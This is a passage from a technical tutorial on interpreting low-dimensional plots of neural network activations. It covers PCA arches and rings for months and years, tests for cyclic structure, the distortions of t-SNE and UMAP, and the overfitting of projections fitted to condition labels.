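Even a random walk produces these curves. Each step goes in a random direction, and in a space with very many dimensions, independent random directions are almost at right angles. The squared distance between two moments of the walk is therefore proportional to the number of steps between them, as in the exact solution. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) derives the same cosines and variance shares for long walks, and a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched them closely. The first 12 components held about 95 percent of the variance, although the walk took a new direction at every step.

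Plots of neural network training treat all of a network's parameters at one moment as a point. Earlier researchers had noticed that two components captured most of the variance in the path these points form. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show that a random walk would look much the same, so this is not evidence of a simple route through parameter space. They compared the theory with the training of ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters. Its curves closely resembled those of a random walk, but the first component held more of the variance, as it would if the walk also drifted steadily in one direction.

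The arch weakens when only items close together on the scale are similar. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated walks with a constant pull towards the origin, which makes positions far apart in time unrelated. With a strong pull, the variance spread more evenly over the components and the curves became unrecognisable.

Population geneticists have argued over similar patterns for decades. In 1978, Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues began using principal component analysis (PCA) to map human genetic variation, and they interpreted the gradients and waves in their maps as traces of specific migrations. But PCA generally produces similar sinusoidal patterns from any spatial data in which nearby places are alike, so the maps are compatible with those migrations but do not show that they happened.

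The same problem arises in neuroscience, with recordings that change smoothly over time. Maxwell Shinn's work on "phantom oscillations" shows that PCA can turn smooth signals, or brief signals shifted in time, into oscillating components. Discussing this work in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) point out that very different datasets can have similar components, which makes it hard to say where a component came from.

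### When a turning point means something

The general shape of an arch reveals little about the data, but the position of its turning point can still be informative. The exact solution assumes steps of equal length, which puts the turning point of the second component halfway along the scale. If the steps in the last third of a scale with many items are twice as long as the others, the turning point instead falls exactly two-thirds of the way along, where the longer steps begin.

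That exact match depends on the numbers in the example. In general, the turning point tends to fall near the middle of the total change, which may be far from the middle of the recorded sequence. Some researchers tracking networks through training have reported turning points that line up with stages of development in a few systems, but the general argument is still a conjecture. Researchers should therefore compare a turning point with separate evidence, such as a sudden change in the network's accuracy, before interpreting it.

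### Why months form a ring and years an arch

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* extends the mathematics of the arch to language. The theory concerns word embedding models, which give each word one fixed vector based on how often it appears near other words. Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ appear near each other. If the vectors have enough dimensions, and under a simplifying assumption, their inner products reproduce

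$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}\approx\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j},$$

which is positive when two words appear together more often than their separate frequencies would predict.

The central assumption is translation symmetry. For months, this means that $M_{ij}$ depends only on the interval between months $i$ and $j$, so March and May have the same value as August and October. The researchers found that this held well in 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles. The values fell off roughly exponentially with the interval, for both months and years.

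Months wrap around, so each row of their matrix is the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are always sines and cosines, a connection that Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, also found for physical lattices. A cycle has no natural starting point, so a sine and a cosine of the same frequency must have the same eigenvalue. If $x_i$ is the position of month $i$ on a circle of circumference 2, its coordinates are proportional to

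$$\big(a_1\cos\pi x_i,\ a_1\sin\pi x_i,\ a_2\cos2\pi x_i,\ a_2\sin2\pi x_i,\ \dots\big).$$

The first two coordinates place the months on a circle. With many items, the amplitudes are close to

$$a_m=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k_m^2}},\qquad k_m=\pi m,$$

where $\sigma$ is the range over which co-occurrence fades. They shrink as the frequency increases, so the slowest waves come first. The third component has two full waves per year and bends the circle into the shape of a saddle.

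Years don't wrap around, so their components are alternating sines and cosines, each with its own frequency and amplitude. The first two components form an open arch, and higher ones add the ripples that other researchers had seen in three-dimensional plots. With $\sigma=2$, the theory for years has the same kernel as the voting model, apart from constants that do not affect the shape, so it predicts the same horseshoe.

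The predictions matched both the Wikipedia word vectors and the activations of Gemma 2 2B. For 48 US states, a version with two spatial dimensions predicted components that vary slowly across the map, and these appeared in the vectors of all the models tested. The theory predicts the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves, but it usually gets their absolute size wrong because real co-occurrence matrices have many negative eigenvalues and the simple version assumes none.

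The theory also explains why linear decoders can read a year from these vectors. A sum of enough sine waves approximates a straight line well, so a decoder can combine the components into a date. The researchers trained a decoder on 60 randomly chosen years between 1900 and 2020 and tested it on the others. Its error fell as they added components, until the number of components approached the number of training years. At that point, the training error fell to zero and the test error peaked.

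### The ring without the months

The most surprising experiment removed the direct evidence for the ring. The researchers set $M_{ij}$ to zero for every pair of months, as if months appeared together no more often than chance would predict, and computed new word vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (In this plot and the main one for word vectors, the researchers left "May" out when computing the components, because it is also a verb.)

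This happens because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. These words follow the same yearly cycle as the months, so their vectors help determine where the months go. Ten highly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The paper includes a proof that, for an idealised vocabulary, adding seasonal words widens the gaps between the leading eigenvalues, and changing the 144 entries for the months then makes less difference.

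### What this does to claims about rings

A ring of months in a model's activations is weak evidence that the model learned it for arithmetic, or for any other purpose. A ring would help with questions such as which month comes five months after November, because adding five months becomes a rotation. But the same ring appears in word vectors, which perform no arithmetic, and it is roughly what we should expect from any system that represents which words go together.

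The theory is consistent with language models using the ring. A model could learn the ring from word statistics and then calculate with it, and the paper cites studies in which language models use such structure. Testing whether a model uses the ring requires intervening on its activations, which a later section covers. The proofs apply only to word embedding models, so the match with Gemma is an empirical finding.

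Departures from the predicted shape may be more informative about a particular model than the shape itself. When the prompt was a month name alone, "May" stayed out of place in every layer of Gemma. In the sentence "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded from layer to layer, which suggests that the model uses context to work out which meaning of "May" is intended. In the Wikipedia vectors, the curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, probably because so many articles discuss them.

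Other departures come from how the model splits text into tokens. Gemma 2 splits years into single digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations. For US states, the largest component of Gemma's activations mainly separated two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest, and the researchers left it out of their figure. If they had kept it, one axis in a plot of the first two components would have mainly shown the number of tokens in the name.

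### Three tests for a ring

The simplest test is to measure the distance between the two ends of the order in the full space. The ends are neighbours in a ring but far apart in an arch, even if their points curl towards each other on the map.

The exact solution for an ordered scale has a cyclic counterpart, a random walk that has to end where it began. With twelve conditions, the squared distance between conditions $m$ steps apart in this walk is proportional to $m(12-m)$. The table sets the distance between neighbours to 1 in both the ordered and the cyclic case.

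| | Ordered scale | Cycle |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First and seventh | 2.45 | 1.81 |
| First and last | 3.32 | 1.00 |
| Variance in the first five components (%) | 61.6, 15.7, 7.2, 4.2, 2.8 | 31.3, 31.3, 8.4, 8.4, 4.2 |
| Kept by two | 77.2% | 62.6% |
| Sign changes in the first four components | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 2, 4, 4 |

Plotting the distances from the first condition to all the others is better than comparing only the two ends, because the ends are also as close as neighbours when all conditions are equidistant. In a ring of months, the distances from January rise until July and then fall. On an ordered scale, they may level off but don't fall. Diaconis and colleagues made such plots for several representatives. Distances from a representative at one end of the order rose steadily along it, and distances from one at the other end fell steadily, as their model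 predicted.

Sampling error can make an arch pass this test. Suppose the true squared distance is 100 between neighbours and 1,100 between the two ends. Adding the bias of 819.2 from the earlier example with ten prompts per condition to both would make the ends seem only 1.44 times as far apart as neighbours, instead of 3.32 times. Cross-validated distances avoid this bias.

Another test is whether the eigenvalues come in equal pairs. A cycle gives such pairs, with one eigenvalue for the sine and one for the cosine, while an ordered scale gives a single large eigenvalue followed by smaller unpaired ones. In real data, the pairs are rarely exactly equal. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein point out that PCA sorts the eigenvalues by size, so components with the same expected variance come out unequal in any finite sample.

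Equal eigenvalues are also not enough to establish a cycle. The second and third eigenvalues of the House votes were close because the two parties had similar internal structures, and a square grid of two unrelated variables can have two equal leading eigenvalues. Researchers should plot each component against the order of the conditions. On an ordered scale, the first component changes sign once and the second twice. In a ring, such as the months of the year, the first two components each make one full wave and change sign twice, counting the step from December back to January.

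The last test asks how often smooth data without a cycle would look as circular as the real data. The researcher generates surrogate datasets, which have the same smoothness as the real one but no connection between the ends:

1. Measure how the squared distance grows with separation, using only months up to six places apart in the order from January to December. Including December and January would build the cycle into the surrogates.
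2. Fit a curve that rises or levels off but never falls, such as one based on an exponential decay of similarity.
3. Draw random centroids that follow this curve, with the same spread across activation dimensions as the real centroids, and add the sampling error expected from the number of prompts.
4. Compute the ratio of the first-to-last distance to the average distance between neighbours, and repeat the procedure a thousand times or so.

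If the real ratio is smaller than almost all the surrogate ratios, smoothness alone is a poor explanation for the ring. Suppose, for example, that similarity falls off exponentially over a range of three months. Months six places apart are then 1.75 times as far apart as neighbouring months, and the two ends, January and December, are 1.85 times as far apart. For the cycle in the table, the corresponding values are 1.81 and 1.00. The two cases are almost indistinguishable at six places, so the distance between December and January is needed to tell them apart.

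Randomly reassigning the months to the centroids would not distinguish a ring from an arch. It destroys the smooth order along with the cycle, so an ordinary arch would also differ significantly from the shuffled data. Several studies of rhythms in human attention had this problem. They shuffled their measurements in time and treated a significant peak as evidence of a rhythm, but any structure in time, including slow drift, can produce such a peak. Shuffling suits other questions, covered in a later section, and projections fitted to a ring need separate tests.

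A control set of real items is a useful addition to simulated data. For example, the twelve grades of American schools have an order but no cycle, and a researcher can put them through the same prompts and analysis as the months. Consecutive years would be a poor control for a model that processes numbers digit by digit, since 1990 and 2000 might look close just because they share a final digit.

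## Using t-SNE and UMAP maps

Metric MDS and PCA are designed to preserve large distances as well as small ones. Two newer methods, t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding) and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), are designed mainly to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours. Researchers often use them to plot thousands of individual activation vectors, because they can show separate clusters where PCA shows a single cloud. The clusters can indicate which vectors are neighbours, but their sizes, shapes and spacing are unreliable.

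### How t-SNE places the points

The method comes from van der Maaten and Hinton's *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008). It first converts the distances $D_{ij}$ from each point $i$ into probabilities:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-D_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(-D_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)} .$$

Near points get high probabilities and distant ones almost none. The width $\sigma_i$ sets how far the neighbourhood of point $i$ reaches, and the researcher controls it through the perplexity,

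$$\text{perplexity}=2^{H_i},\qquad H_i=-\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i} ,$$

which is roughly the number of neighbours that count. The program finds the $\sigma_i$ that gives every point the same perplexity, typically between 5 and 50. It then combines the two directions, $p_{ij}=(p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$, so that the values for all ordered pairs of the $n$ points add up to 1.

For points $y_i$ in the map, t-SNE defines matching values with a different curve:

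$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\ne l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}} .$$

This curve falls off more slowly than the Gaussian in the full space, because a plane has too little room for all the moderately distant neighbours a point can have in many dimensions. If both curves are scaled to equal 1 at zero distance, a point $\sigma_i$ away in the full space should be 0.8 units away in the map, and one $3\sigma_i$ away should be 9.4 units away. A ratio of 3 to 1 becomes almost 12 to 1, which opens up gaps between groups.

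Finally, the program moves the points to reduce the mismatch

$$C=\sum_{i\ne j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}} .$$

Two points attract each other when $p_{ij}>q_{ij}$ and repel each other when $p_{ij}<q_{ij}$. Separating two close neighbours raises the loss a lot, but putting two distant points together raises it only a little.

The function that t-SNE minimizes has many local minima, so the starting positions matter. Van der Maaten and Hinton started from a tiny random cloud of points and multiplied every $p_{ij}$ by 4 for the first 50 steps. This "early exaggeration" pulls natural clusters into tight groups that can move past each other more easily. With a random start, a different seed can produce a different arrangement of the clusters. Some current programs start from the principal components instead.

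### How UMAP differs

UMAP, which McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced in *UMAP* (2018), starts by linking each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours, 15 by default. The weight of a link is

$$w_{j|i}=\exp\!\big(-\max(0,\,D_{ij}-\rho_i)/\sigma_i\big),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the distance from point $i$ to its nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour therefore always has a weight of 1, however far away it is. The program chooses $\sigma_i$ so that the $k$ weights add up to $\log_2 k$, and combines the two directions as $w_{ij}=w_{j|i}+w_{i|j}-w_{j|i}w_{i|j}$. It then arranges the points so that similar weights, computed from the map distances, match these as well as possible. The measure of mismatch is cross-entropy, which penalises both separated neighbours and crowded non-neighbours.

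According to de Bodt and colleagues, the main practical difference between t-SNE and UMAP is that UMAP pulls neighbours together more strongly, so its clusters look tighter. The exact formula for the weights matters little.

### Why condition centroids are a poor input

The perplexity has to be smaller than the number of points, so a typical setting of 30 is impossible for eight centroids. Smaller settings don't help much. In the eight-sentence box, with steps of 3, 2 and 1, the neighbour probabilities for "The dog barks." are:

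| Other sentence | Squared distance | Perplexity 2 | Perplexity 5 | Perplexity 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dogs bark. | 1 | 79.1% | 39.5% | 14.3% |
| The dog barked. | 4 | 12.9% | 21.7% | 14.3% |
| The dogs barked. | 5 | 7.0% | 17.8% | 14.3% |
| The dog does not bark. | 9 | 0.6% | 8.0% | 14.3% |
| The dogs do not bark. | 10 | 0.3% | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| The dog did not bark. | 13 | 0.1% | 3.6% | 14.3% |
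| The dogs did not bark. | 14 | 0.0% | 2.9% | 14.3% |

At a perplexity of 7, all seven other sentences count equally, so the map would be the same for any eight conditions. At a perplexity of 2, the probabilities mostly pair singular sentences with plural ones and hold almost no information about negation, the largest difference in the box. A set of 171 emotion centroids is large enough for a perplexity of 30, but each neighbourhood then covers more than a sixth of the set.

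The usual input is therefore individual activation vectors, such as those of all 1,600 sentences, with each point on the map coloured by condition. The choice of animal may then dominate the map, as with principal components fitted to all the vectors. In that case, the points would form separate clusters for dogs, cats and horses, with all eight conditions mixed in each.

### What the maps lose

Cluster size is unreliable because the neighbourhood width adapts to each point. Suppose the vectors in one condition are typically 1 unit apart and those in another are arranged in the same way but 10 units apart. If the two groups are far apart, $\sigma_i$ is ten times larger in the second group and the probabilities are identical, so the t-SNE objective does not favour drawing the second group larger.

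The distance between clusters on the map is also unreliable, because the probabilities linking two well-separated groups are close to zero whether the groups are 100 or 1,000 units apart in the original space.

De Bodt and colleagues measured these losses on four datasets. The table gives two of their scores for Wikipedia paragraphs that a language model had converted into vectors of 768 numbers, and for gene activity in cells from the mouse cortex. "Distances" is the correlation between distances in the map and in the original data. "Neighbours" is the share of each point's ten nearest neighbours that the map keeps.

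| Method | Text: distances | Text: neighbours | Cells: distances | Cells: neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Metric MDS | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| t-SNE | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| UMAP | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

On the text data, the closest case to an activation plot, PCA and MDS produced a blur, while t-SNE and UMAP showed recognisable topics such as video games and mathematics. But even t-SNE lost about three-quarters of the nearest neighbours. UMAP had a higher distance correlation than t-SNE in only one of the four datasets tested by de Bodt and colleagues, although the review *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* describes it as arguably better at preserving global structure.

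Both methods can also split continuous data into separate clusters. In cells from brain organoids grown for up to 120 days, they obscured gradual development that other methods showed. In human genetic data, a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two parents' clusters.

t-SNE sometimes preserves closed loops. Van der Maaten and Hinton ran it on photographs of 20 objects, each taken from 72 angles, and for many of the objects the photographs formed a ring. Each object's photographs form an unbroken chain of close neighbours. Twelve separate clouds of month activations might not form such a chain, in which case t-SNE could scatter the months in any order.

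### Clusters that look stronger than they are

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that t-SNE recovers clusters that are separated well enough in the data. Real clusters may not meet the proof's conditions. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) gives counter-examples in which t-SNE fails to show clear clusters, and in some of them the plot with the lower t-SNE loss is the worse one.

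The opposite inference, from islands in the map to clusters in the data, is weaker still. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, trace the problem to a simple property of the probabilities. Adding the same constant $A$ to every squared distance changes nothing:

$$\frac{e^{-(D_{ij}^2+A)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_k e^{-(D_{ik}^2+A)/2\sigma_i^2}}=\frac{e^{-D_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_k e^{-D_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}} .$$

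Suppose points in the same group are 1 unit apart and points in different groups are 10 units apart. Adding 10,000 to each squared distance changes these distances to about 100.0 and 100.5. All the points are now almost equidistant, but t-SNE still produces the same two clusters if it starts from the same initial layout.

Bergam and colleagues measured separation with the silhouette score. For a point whose average distance is $a$ to its own cluster and $b$ to the nearest other cluster, the score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. In the example, the score falls from 0.9 to 0.005. They proved that for any clustered dataset with a positive score, there is an "impostor" dataset with a score arbitrarily close to zero and exactly the same possible t-SNE maps. They also built an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 cells, and the two maps were hard to tell apart.

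This property is also useful because prompt-to-prompt variation adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE ignores that amount. In the earlier example of two easily separable conditions 10 units apart in 4,096 dimensions, vectors from the same condition are about 90.5 units apart and vectors from different conditions about 91.1, which gives a silhouette score of only 0.006. Separate clusters in a t-SNE map can therefore reflect a real distinction even when the full-space score is tiny, but the gap between them doesn't show how large the distinction is.

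Maps of nearly equidistant data are also unstable. Starting from 200 equidistant points, Bergam and colleagues changed the distances by no more than about 1 percent and got very different maps. They designed the changes to produce those maps, which random error would rarely do. But activation vectors are often nearly equidistant, and small differences in distance can then determine the whole map.

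A single added point can do similar damage. t-SNE separated 400 points in 2,000 dimensions into two clusters, but it no longer did so after Bergam and colleagues added one point at the overall mean. With independent noise, each point is about √2 times as far from any other point as it is from the mean, so the new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the data. For the same reason, a researcher shouldn't include condition centroids in a t-SNE run with the individual vectors.

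A t-SNE map tends to hide true outliers. The averaging step gives every point at least $1/2n$ of the total probability, which ties even a remote point to some others. In a sample of financial data with 50 fraudulent cases among 5,050, PCA kept most of the frauds apart, while t-SNE mixed them with the rest. The extremely long first-token vectors that stretch a PCA plot could look ordinary in a t-SNE map.

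The proofs cover only t-SNE. In Bergam and colleagues' experiments, UMAP also produced similar clusters for the real data and the impostor, and it was also unstable when points were nearly equidistant, but adding a single point affected it less than t-SNE.

### The elephant dispute

Biologists use these maps to sort cells by gene activity, and the sharpest dispute about the maps began in that field. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the map with its 30 nearest in the gene data. In several mouse datasets, the average Jaccard distance (the share of cells on either list that are not on both) was above 0.7, so on average fewer than 14 of the 30 neighbours matched. Rankings of cell types by their closeness to one another also correlated poorly with the rankings in the gene data, at 0.4 or less.

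In another test, two ways of merging datasets mixed the cells about equally well in the full space, but UMAP showed one result as well mixed and the other as unmixed. Someone comparing two versions of a language model by their UMAP plots could likewise mistake a difference between the plots for a difference between the models' activations.

Chari and Pachter trained a network called Picasso to arrange cells in any chosen outline while preserving distances between cells as well as it could. Their best-known example uses the outline of an elephant. They scored the maps on how well they preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type, compared with the full data. The elephant map scored about as well as the t-SNE and UMAP maps or better, and they concluded that the shapes in such maps are arbitrary.

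Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but objected that both measure distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve. When they predicted each cell's type from its ten nearest neighbours in the map, they were right more than 90 percent of the time with t-SNE and UMAP, and less than 62 percent with the elephant and PCA. t-SNE and UMAP also kept more than 15 percent of the original nearest neighbours, compared with under 5 percent for the other two. Earlier researchers had derived the cell types by clustering, which could have favoured t-SNE and UMAP, so Lause and colleagues repeated the test on simulated cells with known types and got the same result.

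This reply refutes the claim that a t-SNE map is no better than an elephant-shaped plot. It doesn't challenge the evidence that the maps distort distances, which Lause and colleagues accept. They also found much higher silhouette scores in the maps than in the gene data, and took this as a sign that high-dimensional distances are a poor standard. The later proofs support a more cautious reading, because t-SNE can produce a map with a high score from data with almost no relative separation.

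The objection about distances matters more for activation plots than for sorting cells. Claims about ordered lines, grids and parallel displacements depend on distances and directions, so a t-SNE or UMAP map can't support them. Such a map can suggest clusters, which then need checking.

### Checking a neighbour map

De Bodt and colleagues recommend these maps for exploration but advise against clustering or other calculations on the two plotted coordinates. Any pattern seen in a map needs a separate test. They also suggest removing the axis ticks and labels, which have no meaning, and reporting the software version, the settings and any alternatives tried.

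They measure neighbour overlap as

$$Q(k)=\frac1n\sum_i\frac{|N_i^k\cap M_i^k|}{k},\qquad R(k)=\frac{(n-1)Q(k)-k}{n-1-k},$$

where $N_i^k$ and $M_i^k$ are the $k$ nearest neighbours of point $i$ in the full space and in the map. $R(k)$ is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect overlap. The correction is small for 1,600 vectors, where chance overlap for ten neighbours is 0.6 percent. For three neighbours among eight centroids chance is 43 percent, so an overlap of 60 percent gives an $R$ of only 0.3. The researcher should compute the overlap against the original vectors, because many pipelines first reduce them to 30 or 50 principal components, and that step can lose neighbours too.

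A related check is to compute the share of each vector's neighbours that belong to its own condition, both in the map and in the full space. If the share is 95 percent in the map and 60 percent in the full space, the map exaggerates the grouping.

The researcher should also repeat the map with several seeds and perplexities, for example 5, 30 and 100. Starting every run from the principal components can give the same layout each time, which shows only that the program is repeatable. Random starts and random subsets of the prompts are a better test. Separate clusters that appear only at low perplexity may be fragments of a continuous cloud. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* describes a tool that flags points whose positions are doubtful and helps choose settings such as perplexity.

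Researchers should cluster the activations in the full space, and can then compare the clusters with the islands on the map and with the condition labels. Chari and Pachter warn that common software for cell data uses the same neighbour graph for both the clustering and the map, so agreement between the two may not be independent evidence. A method that works directly on the vectors, such as k-means, avoids this problem.

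Researchers should show a PCA map of the same vectors beside the t-SNE or UMAP map. PCA is a linear projection, so groups that a straight line separates in the PCA map are also linearly separable in the full space. If the groups overlap in the PCA map, researchers should plot later components before dismissing the clusters in the t-SNE or UMAP map.

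## Testing projections that were fitted to the labels

PCA can miss a real distinction that accounts for little of the variance. Methods that use the condition labels to choose the axes can show such a distinction, but with a dozen conditions and thousands of dimensions, they can also produce almost any arrangement of the conditions that a researcher looks for.

### Axes from class averages and classifiers

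The simplest label-fitted axis is the line through the centroids of two conditions. With more conditions, a researcher can fit principal components to the centroids and project the individual vectors onto them, a method biologists call between-group PCA. In *Seeing distinct groups where there are none*, Cardini, O'Higgins and Rohlf (2019) found in sampling experiments that this method can show distinct groups in data that contain none. The axes capture all the variation among the centroids, including sampling error, but only a small part of the variation within groups.

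In the earlier example of ten prompts per condition in 4,096 dimensions, if the two conditions do not differ at all, the bias of 819.2 in their squared distance still puts the centroids about 28.6 units apart. Along the line between the centroids, the prompts of each condition have a standard deviation of about 1, so the plot shows two tight clusters with a wide gap between them. New prompts from both conditions would land in the middle of that gap. The false gap shrinks as the number of prompts grows, and *An Exploration of Pathologies of Multilevel Principal Components Analysis* reports the same decline in simulations. Cardini and Polly (2020), in *Cross-validated Between Group PCA Scatterplots*, propose plotting each point on axes fitted without that point.

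Linear discriminant analysis looks for directions $w$ that maximise the ratio of between-class to within-class variance,

$$\frac{w^{T}S_Bw}{w^{T}S_Ww},$$

where $S_B$ and $S_W$ are the between-class and within-class scatter matrices. In high dimensions the denominator can reach zero. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) explains that once the number of dimensions is at least $n-1$, where $n$ is the number of vectors, some direction puts every vector of one class on a single point and every vector of the other class on another. Statisticians call this data piling. It also happens with random labels, so very tight clusters in a discriminant plot of the training data are no evidence of anything. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) shows that independent test data can pile up too, along other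 directions and in the limit of very many dimensions, and those piles do reflect a real difference.

A linear probe (another name for a linear decoder) also gives a direction that can be used as a plot axis, with the same risk.

### Why any shape fits

The problem gets worse when a researcher fits a whole shape, such as a ring formed by the centroids for the twelve months. Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the centroids and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ their target positions on the map, both with their means subtracted. The researcher needs a matrix $W$ with $Wx_i=y_i$ for every $i$.

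The centroids are affinely independent if they span $n-1$ dimensions. In that case $x_1,\dots,x_{n-1}$ are linearly independent, and a linear map can send linearly independent vectors anywhere. So some $W$ sends the first $n-1$ centroids exactly to their targets. The last one follows, because both sets sum to zero:

$$Wx_n=-\sum_{i<n}Wx_i=-\sum_{i<n}y_i=y_n .$$

If the rows of $X$ are the centred centroids and the rows of $Y$ the targets, the smallest such map is $W=Y^{T}B^{+}X$. Here $B=XX^{T}$ is the double-centred matrix from classical scaling, and $B^{+}$ is its pseudo-inverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and keeps the zero eigenvalues at zero.

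Sampling error alone makes twelve centroids in 4,096 dimensions affinely independent almost always, so a projection fitted to the labels can place them in any arrangement with zero stress. It can put the twelve months around a ring in any of 19,958,400 orders, not counting rotations and reflections, or place them on a straight line or a grid.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved a related result in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. A similarity measure that is unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same answer for any two representations whose data points are all linearly independent. They recommend measures that are unaffected only by rotations, reflections and changes in overall size, because those operations preserve relative distances. Requiring perpendicular map axes with a common scale limits $W$ in a similar way, but it doesn't help when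 the months are equidistant, because a plain projection can then show them in any order.

The same freedom underlies a dispute over how models represent categories. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* describes categorical concepts as polytopes, flat-sided figures in representation space. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, obtained similar results from random data and call the polytope finding trivially true in high dimensions. Affinely independent points are always the corners of a polytope.

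### New prompts and new conditions

Researchers usually guard against overfitting by testing on new prompts. This exposes the false gap between two identical conditions, but it doesn't test the order of the months around a ring. A new January prompt has the activation vector $\mu_{\text{Jan}}+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is its deviation from the January centroid, so the map sends it to January's assigned position plus $W\varepsilon$.

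Suppose the months' centroids are all 20 units apart, prompts vary around them with unit variance in every dimension, and she has measured the centroids accurately. If the projection places the months on a ring of radius 1, new prompts scatter around their month's position with a standard deviation of 0.17 in each direction, while neighbouring positions are 0.52 apart. These numbers are the same for the calendar order and every scrambled order, so a scrambled ring passes the test equally well.

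Probing research ran into this problem earlier. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned each English word a random part of speech, the same in every sentence. They then trained probes on vectors from ELMo, a 2018 language model, and tested them on other sentences. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. Most of the words in the test sentences had also appeared in training, and *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best solution to the random task is to look up each word's training label. The ceiling on that task is the share of test words that appeared in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

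*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters in words, avoids the problem by using training and test sets that share no words or tokens. The equivalent for a ring of months is to hold out one month entirely, fit $W$ to the other eleven, then project the held-out month and check where it lands.

The smallest exact $W$ places the missing month at a weighted average of the other months' positions. The weights are the ones that best reconstruct the missing month's centroid from the other centroids. If the months are equidistant, all eleven weights are equal. If they follow the cyclic random walk from the section on rings, the best reconstruction of April is half March and half May. The table compares the calendar order with one that moves around the ring in steps of five months (January, June, November, April and so on).

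| True arrangement | Order imposed | Where held-out April lands |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle | calendar | in April's direction, at 0.87 of the radius |
| Cycle | steps of five | opposite April's position, at 0.87 of the radius |
| Equidistant | either | just past the centre, at 0.09 of the radius |
| Scale from January to December | calendar | in April's direction, at 0.87 of the radius |

In the last row, an ordered scale bent into a ring passes the test for the ten months from February to November and fails only for January and December. December lands on top of November and January on top of February, whereas in a true cycle each would land between its two neighbours. An average over all twelve months could easily hide these failures, so she should report the errors for December and January separately.

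Another test is to scramble the labels by condition, so that every January prompt gets the label August, for instance, and then repeat the same fit and scoring. The real order should score better than almost all the scrambled ones. But four seasons have only three possible circular orders, so scrambling can never give strong evidence for a ring of four.

A researcher can also compare rival shapes, such as a ring, an arch and a line, using the same held-out conditions, number of dimensions and regularisation for each.

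### What regularisation changes

Regularised fits penalise large entries in $W$. Ridge regression, the most common kind, minimises

$$\sum_i\lVert Wx_i-y_i\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert W\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The part of the target that lies along eigenvector $k$ of $B$ then shrinks to a fraction $\lambda_k/(\lambda_k+\alpha)$ of its intended size. Shapes that follow the large eigenvalues survive, and shapes that depend on small ones shrink towards the centre.

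If the months form a cycle with neighbours 10 units apart, the calendar ring has eigenvalues of about 407, and a scrambled ring that orders the months in steps of five has eigenvalues of about 29. At $\alpha=100$, the calendar ring keeps 80 percent of its size and the scrambled ring keeps 23 percent. At $\alpha=0.1$, both keep more than 99 percent, so the penalty barely separates them. Doubling every activation quadruples the eigenvalues, which makes the penalty much weaker at the same $\alpha$. If the months are equidistant, all the eigenvalues are equal and no penalty of this kind can favour one order.

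The eigenvalues also affect how widely new prompts scatter. In the cyclic example, the ring in steps of five scatters them 3.7 times as widely as the calendar ring does. The scatter is therefore some evidence for an order, but only when compared with the scatter under other orders.

### Supervised MDS

The most systematic attempt to test shapes this way is supervised multidimensional scaling (SMDS), which Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*. The researcher chooses a shape by giving the distance $d(y_i,y_j)$ that two labels should have. SMDS then looks for a linear map that reproduces those distances:

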